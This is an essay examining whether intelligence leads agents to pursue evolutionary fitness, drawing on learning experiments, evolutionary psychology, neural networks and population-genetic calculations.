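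If "adaptation executer" covers anyone whose behaviour has adaptations among its causes, it covers everyone, since nobody can act without a brain that selection shaped. The interesting version of the claim is that people's *ends* are evolved ones, which could be true of some people and false of others.

A man who wants to look good at his wedding diets for three months, turning down cake with difficulty. The motives overruling his appetite are probably wanting to be attractive and wanting other people's approval. If so, he should relax the diet once the wedding is over, or if he learns that his fiancée likes him better as he was, and many dieters would. He shows impressive control over how he pursues his goals, but little sign of having a goal beyond his evolved motives.

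A monk gives up sex and children at 25. Evolved motives may again explain this, since monasteries offer company and respect, and many monks hope for a life after death. Some monks would probably leave if people stopped respecting their community. But others have kept their vows in secret under governments that persecuted them, which brought them danger and no respect. Hope for a life after death may explain those cases too. If a monk would keep his vows even after losing that hope, simply because he thinks God deserves it, then he has an end that he learned from his religion and that doesn't closely match any evolved motive. He may still be drawing on evolved capacities for love and loyalty, but directing them at something that selection never favoured.

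Celibacy can raise inclusive fitness, but only under demanding conditions. If the monk would otherwise have had two children, Hamilton's rule requires his brothers and sisters to raise more than four extra children because of his choice. Even if they did, that would not show that he was aiming for this result.

A couple with two children use contraception because they don't want a third. This is Dawkins's own example of rebellion, yet it may involve less resistance than any of the others. The couple want sex and have it, and they love the children they have. Contraception lets them act on both desires, and they have fewer descendants as a result. If the wife longs for another baby but decides against it for the sake of her career, one desire overrules another, as with the dieter. Whether small families lower fitness over several generations is a question about fertility data, but the couple's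 choice doesn't show in either case that their ends have changed.

Finally, a man might donate sperm because he wants as many descendants as possible. He will probably never meet most of the children, so he gets little of the pleasure that parents take in their families, and sexual desire doesn't explain why he donates. A defender of the reply might suggest that he wants to feel important or to leave something of himself behind. We could test this by offering him a public award for generosity if he stops donating. If he wants admiration, he should take the award. If he refuses it, and loses interest in the clinic when he learns that it has been throwing his samples away, then he does want descendants, and he comes close to being an explicit fitness maximiser.

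### Leaving one goal and adopting another

Of the four, only the donor aims at anything like fitness. The dieter aims at approval, the couple at a manageable life and the monk at God. All four can plan, and three of them hold back from something they want or once wanted, but they don't use their self-control to have more descendants.

The argument from intelligence conflates ceasing to have only evolved ends with coming to have fitness as an end. The first can happen without the second, and only the argument's claim about selection could connect them.

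We should expect resisting evolved motives to lower fitness more often than it raises it, because those motives were associated with reproduction in the past and some still are. A woman who learned to ignore hunger, sexual desire and the appeal of babies, and put nothing in their place, would probably have fewer descendants than one who followed them. Resistance raises fitness when following a motive would now reduce it and the person does something more adaptive instead, as when someone at risk of diabetes refuses sugar and stays healthy enough to have children. The more easily people can set their motives aside, the more their fitness depends on keeping their improvised behaviour tied to adaptive goals.

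An agent can also aim at fitness without having escaped its evolved motives. The donor's wish for descendants could have developed from an ordinary evolved desire for a family, which he took unusually far after reading some biology.

### What reflection adds

Besides weighing one want against another, people can ask whether a want is worth having. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described desires about desires, such as an addict's desire to be rid of the desire for a drug. Desires of this kind are central to Stanovich's account of rebellion, because they let people criticise the motives that evolution and upbringing gave them.

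A woman might feel envy whenever her sister succeeds. She could keep quiet about it to avoid spoiling the family dinner, which would be one motive overriding another. But she might also decide that she does not want to be someone who resents her sister's happiness, and practise being glad for her until the envy fades. She would then have changed her ends to some degree, because she would no longer want her sister to fail.

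Feelings respond to practice. Dennett writes that people can learn to tolerate an instinctive dislike of an idea for long enough to test it properly, and that this ability can grow without their noticing. Similarly, many medical students feel sick at their first dissection but are comfortable a year later.

However, people can only judge a motive by other things they care about. The woman judges her envy by her love for her sister and her idea of a decent person, and if she questions those, she will have to rely on something else she values. Stanovich borrows an image from the philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared us to sailors rebuilding their ship at sea, standing on some planks while they replace others. A sceptic can correctly reply that this process started from evolved motives, so evolution is part of the history of whatever motives result. But after enough revision, few of the original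 motives may be left, and two people who began with much the same ones may come to differ so much that one becomes a monk and the other a sperm donor.

Reflection is therefore the argument from intelligence's best support for the claim that agents can have ends that are not simply the ones evolution gave them. It supports much less strongly the claim that they will choose fitness. Suppose a father learns that parental love evolved because it helped to spread genes. He now knows why he loves his daughter, but this gives him no reason to care about the genes instead, just as learning why sugar tastes sweet gives him no reason to want calories. If he later discovered that the hospital had sent him home with someone else's baby, he might be badly shaken but might also go on loving her exactly as before.

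## Learning and intelligence as evolved adaptations

Evolutionary psychologists reply to the argument from intelligence that the abilities to learn and plan are themselves adaptations. This reply depends on an argument about what any learner needs:

1. A learner needs a standard of success, something that makes it treat some results as better than others.
2. The environment does not supply this standard.
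3. A learner with no prior assumptions about the world faces too many possibilities to search.
4. So any learner that works already has standards and assumptions, and in animals these ultimately come from selection.

### Where standards of success come from

A simple rule describes much of trial-and-error learning. The learner keeps an estimate V(a) of how good each action a is, and after trying the action it changes the estimate to

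V(a) + α·(r − V(a)),

where r is how good the result was and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the speed of learning. Suppose that a toddler's estimate for touching a shiny stove is 2, and that α is one half. She touches the stove and burns her finger, which counts as −10. Her new estimate is 2 + ½ × (−12) = −4, and she keeps her hands off in future.

The stove supplies the heat, but her nervous system scores the burn as −10. If it scored burns as +10, the same accident could leave her with an estimate of 6, and she would learn just as efficiently to put her hand on the stove.

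Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Origins of domain specificity*, add that what counts as a mistake differs from one part of life to another. They imagine an ancestral hunter-gatherer with an all-purpose learning mechanism who somehow works out that sex leads to children. If he concludes that he should have sex at every opportunity, he will have sex with his sisters, and some of the children will have inherited disorders. If he then learns that avoiding sex with relatives improves his fitness, he may start to avoid relatives altogether, which would be another mistake because helping them also improves his fitness.

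Fitness explains why both are mistakes, but it can't serve as a single standard for learning because nobody can observe it in time. Tooby and Cosmides give the example of a six-month-old baby whose body could devote either 12 or 14 per cent of its energy to the immune system. The difference may affect whether she has a child at 42, but by then she cannot go back and try the other percentage.

Small effects are hard to detect even with many lives to compare. Suppose that people have four surviving children on average, with a variance of four, and that one diet leads to 1 per cent more children than another. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a statistician would have to follow about 39,000 people on each diet. Selection adds up the results of many thousands of lives, but an individual has only one life to learn from.

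Unlike the baby, a modern woman can read medical studies, which pool data from many people, and estimate how smoking would affect her chances of having healthy children. But the studies will change what she does only if she already cares about her health or about having children.

The premise about standards applies most clearly to learning what to do. When an animal learns only that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs did, the only standard is accuracy.

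Tooby and Cosmides use the same point to distinguish two kinds of flexibility. A lump of clay is flexible because it can take any shape. An animal that was flexible in this way could do anything with its body and would soon die, because most of those actions would be useless or fatal. Flexibility helps an animal only if it can also tell what to try to achieve and which responses are likely to achieve it. They call this a "guidance system" and argue that flexible behaviour could evolve only along with one.

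### Too many possibilities

Even a learner that knows what it wants has to find a way to get it. Tooby and Cosmides suppose that a person can do any of 100 things each minute, such as raising an arm or tossing a book. That gives 10,000 possible sequences after two minutes, a trillion after six and 10¹²⁰ after an hour, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Computer scientists call this *combinatorial explosion* because the number of alternatives multiplies with each further choice.

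The figure rules out only a learner that compares every alternative, which no sensible learner would try to do. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that there are also about 10¹²⁰ possible games of chess, yet computers now play chess better than any human after examining a minute fraction of them. They can do this because they have a goal and some way of telling which moves deserve attention.

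A learner can use experience to learn about untried cases only if it already assumes something about how they relate to the cases it has tried. Suppose that ten kinds of berry grow in a forest, and that each is either safe or poisonous. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns. A girl who has tried nine kinds and found them all safe has ruled out all but two patterns, one in which the tenth kind is safe and one in which it is poisonous. If she began by treating all 1,024 patterns as equally likely, these two are still equally likely, so she has learned nothing about the tenth kind. If she had instead assumed that berries with similar leaves have similar effects, she could have learned about the tenth kind from any of the nine with similar leaves.

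Human infants seem to have assumptions of this kind. Cosmides and Tooby cite experiments in which babies only a few months old showed surprise when one solid object appeared to pass through another. A baby without such assumptions would have no reason to be surprised if a toy train went through a block of wood.

Cosmides and Tooby think that many of our assumptions are much more specific than this, because a mechanism can assume more about a narrow class of things than about a broad one. For example, a frog's eye contains cells that respond to small, dark, moving shapes, which works well for finding insects but not for finding objects in general. A mind with specialised mechanisms can also use general ones. Cosmides and Tooby agree that some general methods, such as forming associations and adjusting behaviour to its consequences, are very useful, but they object to the idea of a mind that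 has only general methods.

The berry example only partly supports them. It shows that a learner needs some assumptions, but a very general one would be enough, such as that similar things behave similarly. Experiments are needed to determine whether animals have more specific assumptions.

### What rats and monkeys learn

In the best-known experiment, published in 1966, the psychologists John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water from a tube that set off a flash of light and a click whenever a rat licked it. They then made some rats ill with X-rays or a poison, and gave others an electric shock. Later they tested the flavour separately from the light and click. The rats that had been ill avoided the flavoured water but were much less bothered by the flashes and clicks. The rats that had received shocks did the opposite.

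The rats learned as if illness came from food and sudden pain came from something they could see or hear, which is usually true outside a laboratory. All of them had encountered the taste, light and noise together, so if they had linked whatever occurred together, both groups should have avoided all three. In another experiment published that year, Garcia, Frank Ervin and Koelling found that rats learned to avoid a taste even when the illness came more than an hour later. Most other associations require the two events to be much closer in time, but food often takes hours to make an animal ill.

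Adult rats have eaten many meals, so they might have learned from experience that illness comes from food, and Garcia and Koelling's results do not rule this out. In 1982 Gary Gemberling and Michael Domjan did a similar experiment with one-day-old rats, which had hardly had time to learn which causes go with which effects. The pups learned to avoid a taste after a poison and a texture after a shock, but not the other way round.

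Michael Cook and Susan Mineka studied how rhesus monkeys learn fear from other monkeys. In an experiment they published in 1990, monkeys that had grown up in a laboratory and were not afraid of snakes watched videos of another monkey reacting with fear to one object and calmly to another. Cook and Mineka had edited the videos so that the same frightened behaviour appeared to be a response to either a toy snake or artificial flowers. Monkeys that saw the frightened reaction to the snake became afraid of snakes, but those that saw it paired with flowers did not become afraid of flowers.

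The difference seems to be specific to fear, rather than a result of monkeys finding snakes easier to notice or remember. When Cook and Mineka used the same images in a task where monkeys had to tell pictures apart to get food, monkeys learned about equally quickly with snakes and with flowers.

These experiments are strong evidence that some learning relies on specific assumptions, but they also show how limited such assumptions can be. The monkeys had no fear of snakes until they saw another monkey's fear, so they inherited a readiness to learn. The food task supports general learning as strongly as the videos count against it, because the monkeys had no trouble learning about flowers when flowers led to food.

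### Planning for new situations

Tooby and Cosmides argued in 1990 that planning also depends on the evolutionary past. A defender of the argument from intelligence could accept all this about rats and monkeys but reply that planning is different, because a planner can consider things that have never happened to her species. But a planner still needs goals and ways of recognising progress towards them. She cannot foresee how her actions will affect her fitness, so her goals have to rely on cues that correlated with fitness in the past. She also has to categorise each situation before she can decide what to do, because a mind that treated every event as unique could never apply anything it knew.

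Tooby and Cosmides argue that these categories reflect situations that recurred over evolutionary time, such as being chased by a predator, having few friends or having an unfaithful partner. Emotions respond to such situations by changing how the rest of the mind works. Suppose a woman finds affectionate messages from a stranger on her husband's phone. Her Pleistocene ancestors had no phones, but many had unfaithful partners, and she feels the same jealousy they did. She remembers oddities from recent months that now make sense, wants to find out more, and thinks about confronting him or leaving. She may do this very cleverly, but her aims come with the jealousy.

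Imagined events can arouse emotions too, so a father who pictures his daughter falling from a balcony may put up a railing. Tooby and Cosmides conclude that if people maximise anything, they are "ancestral-environment fitness-cue maximizers".

This account is convincing for jealousy, but less so for filling in a tax return or trying to prove a theorem about prime numbers, neither of which obviously belongs to an ancestral category. Tooby and Cosmides could answer that people understand a tax return by combining older ideas, such as quantities, debts and punishment. They may be right, but if people can combine old categories freely, those categories restrict thought very little, just as the 26 letters of the alphabet don't limit what English books can be about.

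### From dedicated to improvisational intelligence

Cosmides and Tooby later developed this idea of combination into a proposal about how human intelligence evolved. They start from *dedicated intelligence*, which a mechanism has if it is well designed to solve a fixed set of recurring problems. For example, desert ants wander in search of food and then walk straight home across ground without landmarks. The tick also has dedicated intelligence, although it has no idea of a goal.

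Colour vision shows how well such mechanisms work and how they fail. A banana looks yellow at noon and at sunset, even though at sunset it reflects more red light than yellow, because the visual system corrects for natural changes in daylight. The correction fails under sodium lamps, which light many car parks but which none of our ancestors encountered, so red, green and blue cars all look muddy brown.

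Cosmides and Tooby illustrate improvisational intelligence by comparing a bison with a !Kung San hunter. Bison find suitable grass in much the same way wherever they live. The hunter poisons his arrows with the larvae of a single local species of beetle. Many human groups never had this beetle, and some do not use arrows or hunt at all. The hunter succeeds by using a chain of links from larva to poison to arrow to meat, none of which held across the whole species for long enough to shape an adaptation for using it.

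Selection can build a mechanism only in response to conditions that recur over many generations, so it is puzzling that it could produce a mind that exploits conditions that don't. Cosmides and Tooby admit that probably nobody can fully explain this, but they suggest how it might have happened.

They begin by bundling specialised mechanisms. A mind with separate mechanisms for understanding animals, tools and other people can deal with more situations than a mind with only one. General rules of reasoning can then become useful too, because the specialised mechanisms supply information to reason about and reduce the number of possibilities to consider.

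A mind with many mechanisms can also combine familiar categories in new ways. We can think of the same man as a heavy object, an animal, somebody's son, a possible partner or a person with mistaken beliefs. Thirty such categories, each of which could apply or not apply to a situation, would allow more than a billion combinations, most of which no ancestor would ever have met. The hunter can form a new combination from old ideas by treating the larva as a living thing, its poison as something that harms bodies, the arrow as a projectile and the antelope as prey.

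Relying on local facts is also risky, because a fact that is useful in one place may be dangerous in another. "The mushrooms are edible" may be true here and false three miles away. Cosmides and Tooby therefore propose that the mind tags information with where, when or for whom it holds. Suppose a hunter knows that someone has moved his friend Bo's arrows from the camp, but that Bo believes they are still there. The hunter can predict that Bo will look for them at the camp, but he should not go there to fetch them himself. Without the tag "Bo believes", he would mistake Bo's false belief for a fact.

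Tags also make it safer to reason about things that have not happened. A mother who imagines a knife on the edge of the counter can foresee that her baby might reach for it. She needs to remember this conclusion without coming to believe that the baby has hurt herself, because one false belief could lead her to infer others.

The proposal gives a plausible account of how new behaviour could come from old mechanisms, but it is a sketch, and Cosmides and Tooby offer little direct evidence that human intelligence evolved in this order. They predict that improvisation should stall when people meet something genuinely new, which they say seems accurate. But people did eventually learn quantum mechanics, which has few obvious counterparts in Pleistocene life, although it took them a long time, so perhaps they stalled at first.

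### The case for domain-general mechanisms

Critics think Cosmides and Tooby have underestimated domain-general mechanisms, which apply the same rules to many kinds of content. Chiappe and MacDonald (2003) make this case in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning* without returning to the blank slate. They accept that people could not have evolved as purely general-purpose problem solvers, because such people would have no problems they wanted to solve.

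Chiappe and MacDonald argue that evolved motives fill this gap. A hungry child might cry for her mother, copy her brother, discover by accident that a cupboard contains bread, or plan how to climb up to it. Hunger gives her a reason to look for food and a way to recognise success, without specifying how to get it. One learning mechanism could therefore serve hunger, the fear of cold and the desire for approval. Cosmides and Tooby argue that because different parts of life need different standards of success, they also need different mechanisms. This is true of the mechanisms that judge results, but a single mechanism could still do the learning.

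The critics also view the ancestral environment differently. Chiappe and MacDonald cite pollen records showing that parts of Europe alternated between moist forest and cold, dry steppe over the past million years, sometimes with large shifts within decades. In their view, such unpredictable changes favoured people who could solve unfamiliar problems. Tooby and Cosmides had denied that novelty could act as a selection pressure the way temperature does, because novel events have nothing in common for a mechanism to respond to.

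A mechanism needs some regularity to exploit, but the regularity can be very abstract. The next drought may kill different plants from the last one, but a method that worked yesterday will probably work today, and a neighbour who looks well fed is worth copying. A general learner can exploit regularities like these without knowing which plants will survive. *Domains, Brains and Evolution* tentatively proposes that several related selection pressures acting at once might produce relatively general-purpose mechanisms. It adds that it may often be impossible to draw a firm line between general and specific features.

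Animals provide some of the evidence. The biologist Bernd Heinrich hung meat from a perch on a long string, a problem ravens had not faced in their evolution. Chiappe and MacDonald describe how some ravens reached the meat by pulling up some string with the beak, holding it down with a foot and pulling again. They solved the problem suddenly, soon after seeing it, without long trial and error. The individual movements may be innate, but the sequence was new. Wild birds also improvise. House sparrows have learned to open the doors of a bus station by triggering the automatic sensors, and groups of birds with relatively large forebrains have more recorded innovations in finding food.

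The sparrows count against Cosmides and Tooby's claim that only one lineage in four billion years has evolved improvisational intelligence. It is less clear that they show a general ability, since a sparrow might be good at exploring new sources of food and bad at other new problems.

Researchers can test for a general ability by checking whether individuals that do well on one task also do well on others. People tend to do so even across very different mental tests, and statisticians summarise this pattern with a single factor called *g*. Louis Matzel and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2003, when they gave 56 mice five learning tasks that relied on different senses, movements and motives. A single factor accounted for 38 per cent of the variation in performance.

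In *The evolution of general intelligence* (2017), Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed studies of this kind and concluded that the evidence was consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates. But they warned that a statistical factor does not by itself establish a general ability. Calm mice, for example, might do better on every task because they are less distracted. Even without such a confounder, distinct abilities may be correlated. People who run fast may also tend to throw far, although they run with their legs and throw with their arms.

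Burkart and colleagues also distinguish between primary modules, which develop automatically with fixed content, and secondary modules, which individuals acquire through learning and practice. Reading is a secondary module. Practised readers recognise words quickly and can't easily stop themselves, but writing is only about 5,000 years old, so reading can't be an adaptation. A fast, specialised skill in an adult is therefore weak evidence that selection produced a mechanism for it. Garcia and Koelling's pattern is better evidence because day-old rats show something similar.

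*The Evolution of the Human Mind* objects more bluntly that human general intelligence is very unlikely to be a large collection of specific skills working together. That suspicion is reasonable, but Cosmides and Tooby's proposal about new combinations is meant to explain how such a collection could look general. The disagreement is also partly about what "module" means. *Modularity in cognition* defends the idea that the mind consists of modules, but it defines a module as a mechanism with a specialised function, whether or not it is fast, automatic or isolated from the rest of the mind. If learning what leads to reward counts as such a function, a mechanism that does this for all kinds of reward might be a module.

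### Neural networks and the search premise

Artificial neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units, offer another test. In 1992 Tooby and Cosmides were scathing about psychologists who kept hoping that a new technology would vindicate general-purpose learning. Psychologists had earlier looked to wax impressions, telephone switching and digital computers, and were now looking to neural networks. Tooby and Cosmides thought that, as a matter of logic, every such technology would need structure specific to its subject matter. They also cited formal work that they took to show that no known general strategy could learn language.

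Neural networks are now strong evidence against that prediction. Large language models learn grammar by predicting the next piece of text, even though their designers do not build in nouns or verbs. Very similar networks learn to process images, sounds and computer code. Learning a language therefore does not logically require built-in structure specific to language.

But these networks still make assumptions. Andrew Gordon Wilson argued in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that large networks do well on new examples because they combine a very flexible range of possible solutions with a soft preference for simple ones. This preference would help the girl with the berries choose between her two remaining patterns, because "all ten kinds are safe" is simpler than "all the kinds are safe except the tenth". The assumption could be disastrously wrong, but it gives her a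 reason to expect one pattern rather than the other, and it isn't specific to berries.

Learners with more general assumptions usually need more data. DeepSeek trained its V3 language model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. A child may hear roughly 100 million words by the age of 13, over 100,000 times fewer. This difference is consistent with children bringing more specific assumptions to language, but it doesn't prove that they do, since they can also see and touch the things people talk about. Some data is also dangerous to collect. A rat that needed a thousand poisonous meals to learn what to avoid would die before it could use what it learned.

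DeepSeek's later work illustrates that a learning system's need for assumptions is distinct from its need for a standard of success. In January 2025 the company described R1-Zero, which it made by training V3 further through trial and error. A program rewarded the model for correct final answers and for setting out its work in the required format. Nobody showed it worked solutions at this stage. Its success rate on the 2024 problems from a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. The model developed its methods through training, but engineers had decided what counted as success, and if the program had rewarded wrong answers, the model would have learned to give them.

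The model's earlier training on text made this search possible. A network with random connections would have produced gibberish and almost never a correct answer to reward. Yang Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that, with enough attempts at each problem, models without the reward training solved at least as many problems as models with it. They concluded that the rewards mainly made the models more likely to use solutions they could already produce. Researchers at the chip company Nvidia soon reported that longer reward training could produce solutions that the original model missed even after many attempts, so that conclusion is still disputed.

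A weaker form of the search premise therefore holds. A learner needs assumptions, but they can be very general if it has enough data and can tolerate enough mistakes. The case for specialised mechanisms in animals has to rest on how much data learning requires and how harmful the mistakes are, which vary between tasks. For example, finding out by trial which foods are poisonous is much more dangerous than finding out how to open a box.

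### What an evolved origin leaves open

Even if Chiappe and MacDonald are largely right that people use one powerful learning mechanism to serve a modest number of evolved motives, the premise about standards of success would be unaffected. The child who works out how to reach the bread still needs hunger, or something like it, to make the bread worth reaching. If she became ten times better at learning, she would get better at finding food, but she would have no more reason to care about her fitness. The reply therefore answers the argument from intelligence on an important point, because intelligence alone does not make an agent pursue fitness.

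The reply does not show that what people learn is adaptive. In 1978 the psychologist Ilene Bernstein reported an experiment with children who were having chemotherapy. Some of them ate an unusual flavour of ice cream shortly before a treatment that caused nausea, and were later less likely to choose that flavour than children in comparison groups. They had learned much as an ancestor who ate a bad fruit would have, but because the drugs had made them ill, they learned to avoid a harmless food.

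More intelligence can make such failures worse. An evolved standard rewards whatever produces the right signals, and a clever learner may find ways to produce them that do nothing for fitness. Chemists have made saccharin, which tastes sweet but provides no energy, and heroin, which produces intense pleasure and can kill. Developing these products took considerable intelligence, yet heroin has probably not given its users more descendants.

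The reply also doesn't show that people can pursue only ancestral ends. A learner needs a standard to begin with, but the premises allow it to use that standard to acquire another. A boy might start playing the piano because he likes his mother's praise, and in the process learn to hear when a phrase sounds wrong. Thirty years later he may spend an evening alone working on four bars because they still don't sound right.

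Perhaps he still imagines an audience, or perhaps people evolved to enjoy mastering skills. His ability to learn evolved, but that does not settle the matter.

The premises also leave open whether some people have fitness as an end. If selection can give a child a desire for sweetness, it might also be able to give an adult a desire for descendants.

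## Whether selection favours agents that aim at fitness

According to the argument from intelligence, a desire for descendants should spread, because whatever actively maximises its fitness has higher fitness "by definition". But an agent can try to maximise its fitness and fail, so selection favours agents that try only if they leave more descendants than agents that want food, sex and company for their own sake.

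### What follows from the definition

Aiming to maximise fitness guarantees the highest expected fitness only for an ideal agent. Suppose an agent knows the true probability of every outcome, given the information it has, and can work out the consequences of each action instantly and without effort. If it always chooses the action with the highest expected fitness, no agent with the same information and options can do better on average, but another may do equally well. A woman who eats a ripe peach because it tastes sweet benefits as much as a woman who first calculates its effect on her descendants. If the two always behave alike, selection cannot favour the one who calculates.

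Real agents have false beliefs, and a stronger desire for descendants can make a false belief more harmful. In many societies, people have believed that the milk a mother produces in the first days after birth is bad for the baby, although it helps protect newborns from infection. A mother who thinks the milk is harmful and cares only about descendants will throw it away, while one who enjoys breastfeeding may feed it to her baby.

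An agent's motives may also affect its options, because other people respond to them. A woman choosing a husband may prefer a man who loves her to one who would leave as soon as leaving promised him more descendants. The economist Robert Frank argued in 1988 that love and other emotions can benefit people by making their promises believable. A man who didn't love her could pretend to, but he might have to keep up the pretence for decades.

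### Why fitness is hard to calculate

Nobody can count a woman's descendants until long after her death, since her grandchildren may still be having children. Even then, the total would be little help in judging which of her choices were good, because she might have made excellent choices and lost her family in a flood. If one of her sons died at five, the cause might have been dirty water, an infection caught from a neighbour or something she ate while pregnant.

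Tooby and Cosmides cite pregnancy sickness as a response that an individual could hardly learn from its effects on fitness. The biologist Margie Profet proposed that it protects the embryo by putting women off foods that contain toxins. If she is right, a woman without this response would have to learn to avoid those foods by connecting a miscarriage or a birth defect with a vegetable she had eaten weeks or months before, even though most women who ate it would have had healthy babies.

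A planner does not always have to wait for the final result. Someone can plant an oak for shade that she will never sit in, and a mother can judge how well she is feeding her baby by whether he gains weight. But weight gain helps her plan for fitness only if she knows that the two are connected. Selection could make her care directly about whether her baby thrives, but she would then have a proxy goal, and also wanting fitness would usually change little. Otherwise, she has to discover the connection herself or learn it from someone who has.

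Calculation also takes energy and time. An adult's brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and someone who hears a growl behind her has no time to estimate how each possible response would affect her fitness.

A commenter on Kaj Sotala's post *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* points out that a dragonfly's brain is too small to understand what fitness is, and that a large enough brain would need more space and energy than a dragonfly's way of life allows. The commenter thinks that people who explicitly maximised fitness would also have done worse for most of human evolution, because they would have made too many mistakes. This is plausible, but the commenter offers no data.

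Finally, people need some concept of fitness before they can aim at it, but the concept need not be scientific. Long before Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859 and Hamilton worked out inclusive fitness in 1964, people could aim to have many descendants, which is close to aiming at fitness. In the Book of Genesis, God promises Abraham as many descendants as there are stars, as something a man might want. Not having a scientific concept was therefore a weaker obstacle than not knowing what affects fitness.

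### A difference of 1 per cent

Suppose that people who drink from a river have two surviving children on average, and that people who drink from a nearby spring have 1 per cent more, or 2.02. The standard deviation, which measures how much people differ around the average, is two children in both groups. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level, a statistician would need

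n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

people in each group, where σ is the standard deviation and d is the difference between the averages. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance level and chance of detection. With σ = 2 and d = 0.02, n is about 157,000.

The formula assumes that the families are independent and that the two groups differ only in where they drink. If richer people lived near the spring, even 157,000 lives in each group would not show whether the water made the difference. The earlier example of two diets needed a quarter as many, 39,000, because people there had four children on average instead of two, which made a 1 per cent effect twice as large.

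Someone choosing between a river and a spring that are equally convenient can reasonably act on evidence too weak to satisfy a statistician. But a few lives provide almost no evidence. Even if she observed the whole lives of 100 people who drank from each source, and chose the one whose drinkers had more children, she would choose correctly only about 53 per cent of the time. Larger effects are much easier to detect. If spring water led to one extra child on average, 63 lives in each group would be enough to satisfy the statistician, and a village that remembered its family histories might notice the difference too.

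Selection can act on an effect that nobody notices. Suppose a mutation in one person gives its bearers 1 per cent more surviving children, perhaps by making them prefer the taste of spring water. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane showed in 1927 that a new mutation with a small advantage s has a chance of roughly 2s of spreading through a large population, so this one has a chance of about 2 per cent. His result assumes a steady population size, a constant advantage, and numbers of children whose variance equals their mean, as it would if births and deaths were independent random events.

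The number of children in this example varies more than that, with a mean of two and a variance of four. A more general approximation for the chance of spreading is 2s/v, where v is the variance in the number of copies of the mutation that a carrier passes on. Each child has a one in two chance of inheriting the mutation, so v is ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 4 = 1.5. The chance of spreading is then about 1.3 per cent, or 1 in 75.

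Most copies of this useful mutation therefore disappear, usually because the first few carriers happen not to pass it on. But the 1 per cent advantage still makes the mutation more than 250 times as likely to spread to everyone as one with no effect, which would have a 1 in 20,000 chance in a population of 10,000. If the useful mutation arises 225 times, there is a 95 per cent chance that it will eventually spread to everyone.

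The mutation spreads if its carriers keep leaving slightly more copies of it than other people leave of the alternative. This doesn't require anyone to work out, as a statistician would, whether spring water is better.

Evolved tastes can therefore reflect facts that no individual could have discovered, and someone who ignores her tastes and relies on her own calculations loses the benefit of those facts. A sophisticated fitness maximiser might avoid this by treating her tastes as evidence. If bitter food made her feel sick during pregnancy, she could infer that the feeling had probably helped her ancestors, and so decide not to eat it. But she would need to know some evolutionary theory for this, and would end up doing what the feeling already inclined her to do.

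### Whether the goal is impossible to build

Tooby and Cosmides think that goals such as "maximize your fitness" and "have as many offspring as possible" are probably impossible to build into any computational system. They support this claim with references rather than an argument, but give relevant reasons later in their 1992 chapter. They say that nobody can observe how a decision affects fitness, and they think that no known general method of problem-solving can solve problems of motivation, such as what an animal should want.

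These reasons count against learning from fitness, but they do not rule out planning for it, because people often plan for things they will never observe. A man who writes a will, for example, is trying to affect what happens after his death.

A simple program shows that the claim is too strong. Suppose creatures in a computer simulation live on a grid of 25 squares, and each turn a creature can move, eat or split in two. A program that controls one creature and knows the rules could calculate how many descendants each action would lead to, on average, ten turns later, and choose the action with the highest number. Its explicit goal would be to have as many descendants as possible. People provide another counterexample. Tooby and Cosmides regard the human mind as a computational system, so if even one sperm donor really wants as many offspring as possible, such a system can have that goal.

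The claim is more convincing as a point about difficulty. An animal with only a desire for fitness and a general ability to reason would soon die. A newborn baby has to suck long before she can understand that milk will keep her alive, let alone that staying alive will allow her to have children. Any animal that aimed at fitness would need other motives until it could reason well enough, and probably afterwards too.

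But an animal could have a desire for fitness as well as its other motives. Tooby and Cosmides accept that a mind with specialised mechanisms can also use general ones, and the same applies to general goals. Selection could favour adding a desire for fitness to motives such as hunger and jealousy if the addition increased the animal's fitness by enough to outweigh its disadvantages.

### Fitness as a measure of selection

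In a post alternatively titled *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, Sotala argues that selection favours particular traits, and that fitness only measures how strongly it favours them. He rejects the idea that selection must be pushing minds to aim at fitness because fitness is what it favours.

He illustrates this with someone who breeds moths because she likes light ones. Suppose a single gene with a light and a dark version affects their colour, and 60 per cent of the copies in her 100 moths are light. She lets all 36 moths with two light copies breed, along with 36 of the 48 with one of each and 8 of the 16 with two dark copies. If each breeding moth passes on 100 copies of the gene, the light copies in the original population leave an average of 45 copies each and the dark copies 32.5. The light version then makes up 67.5 per cent of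 the copies in the next generation.

The breeder is selecting for light moths, and the numbers 45 and 32.5 measure how much she favours them. It would be odd to say that she is selecting for high fitness. *Concepts of fitness and selection* reaches a similar view more formally. It compares four definitions of fitness and argues that on each of them fitness measures the intensity of selection, which explains why biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

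Sotala adds that anything selected ends up with the highest fitness "by definition". The argument from intelligence relies on this phrase, but here it is true and has no bearing on what an agent should want. If the breeder had preferred dark moths, the dark version would have had the highest fitness by definition. The definition applies to whichever trait wins, so we cannot use it to predict whether a desire for fitness will beat a desire for sugar.

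The traits that selection favours also change. Some bacteria produce a toxin that kills their competitors and an antidote that protects the bacteria making it. Once these bacteria take over, the whole population has the antidote, so bacteria that stop making the toxin save energy and spread. When the toxin has disappeared, bacteria that stop making the antidote spread as well. The population is then vulnerable to the toxin again, and the cycle can restart. Sotala concludes that we should expect minds to pursue the particular things that selection favoured, such as their children's survival, but have no reason to expect them to pursue fitness.

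The commenter who mentioned the dragonfly questions whether the changes matter so much. If selection favours long fur in a cold climate and short fur in a warm one, then it has favoured the rule "if it is cold, grow long fur; otherwise, grow short fur" all along. Some animals follow such rules. Horses, for example, grow thicker coats for the winter. In principle, a rule could give the best response to every possible environment, and selection would always favour that response. The commenter thinks the obstacle is complexity. A longer rule is harder to maintain, and the parts an animal never uses tend to decay, as the eyes of many cave fish have done.

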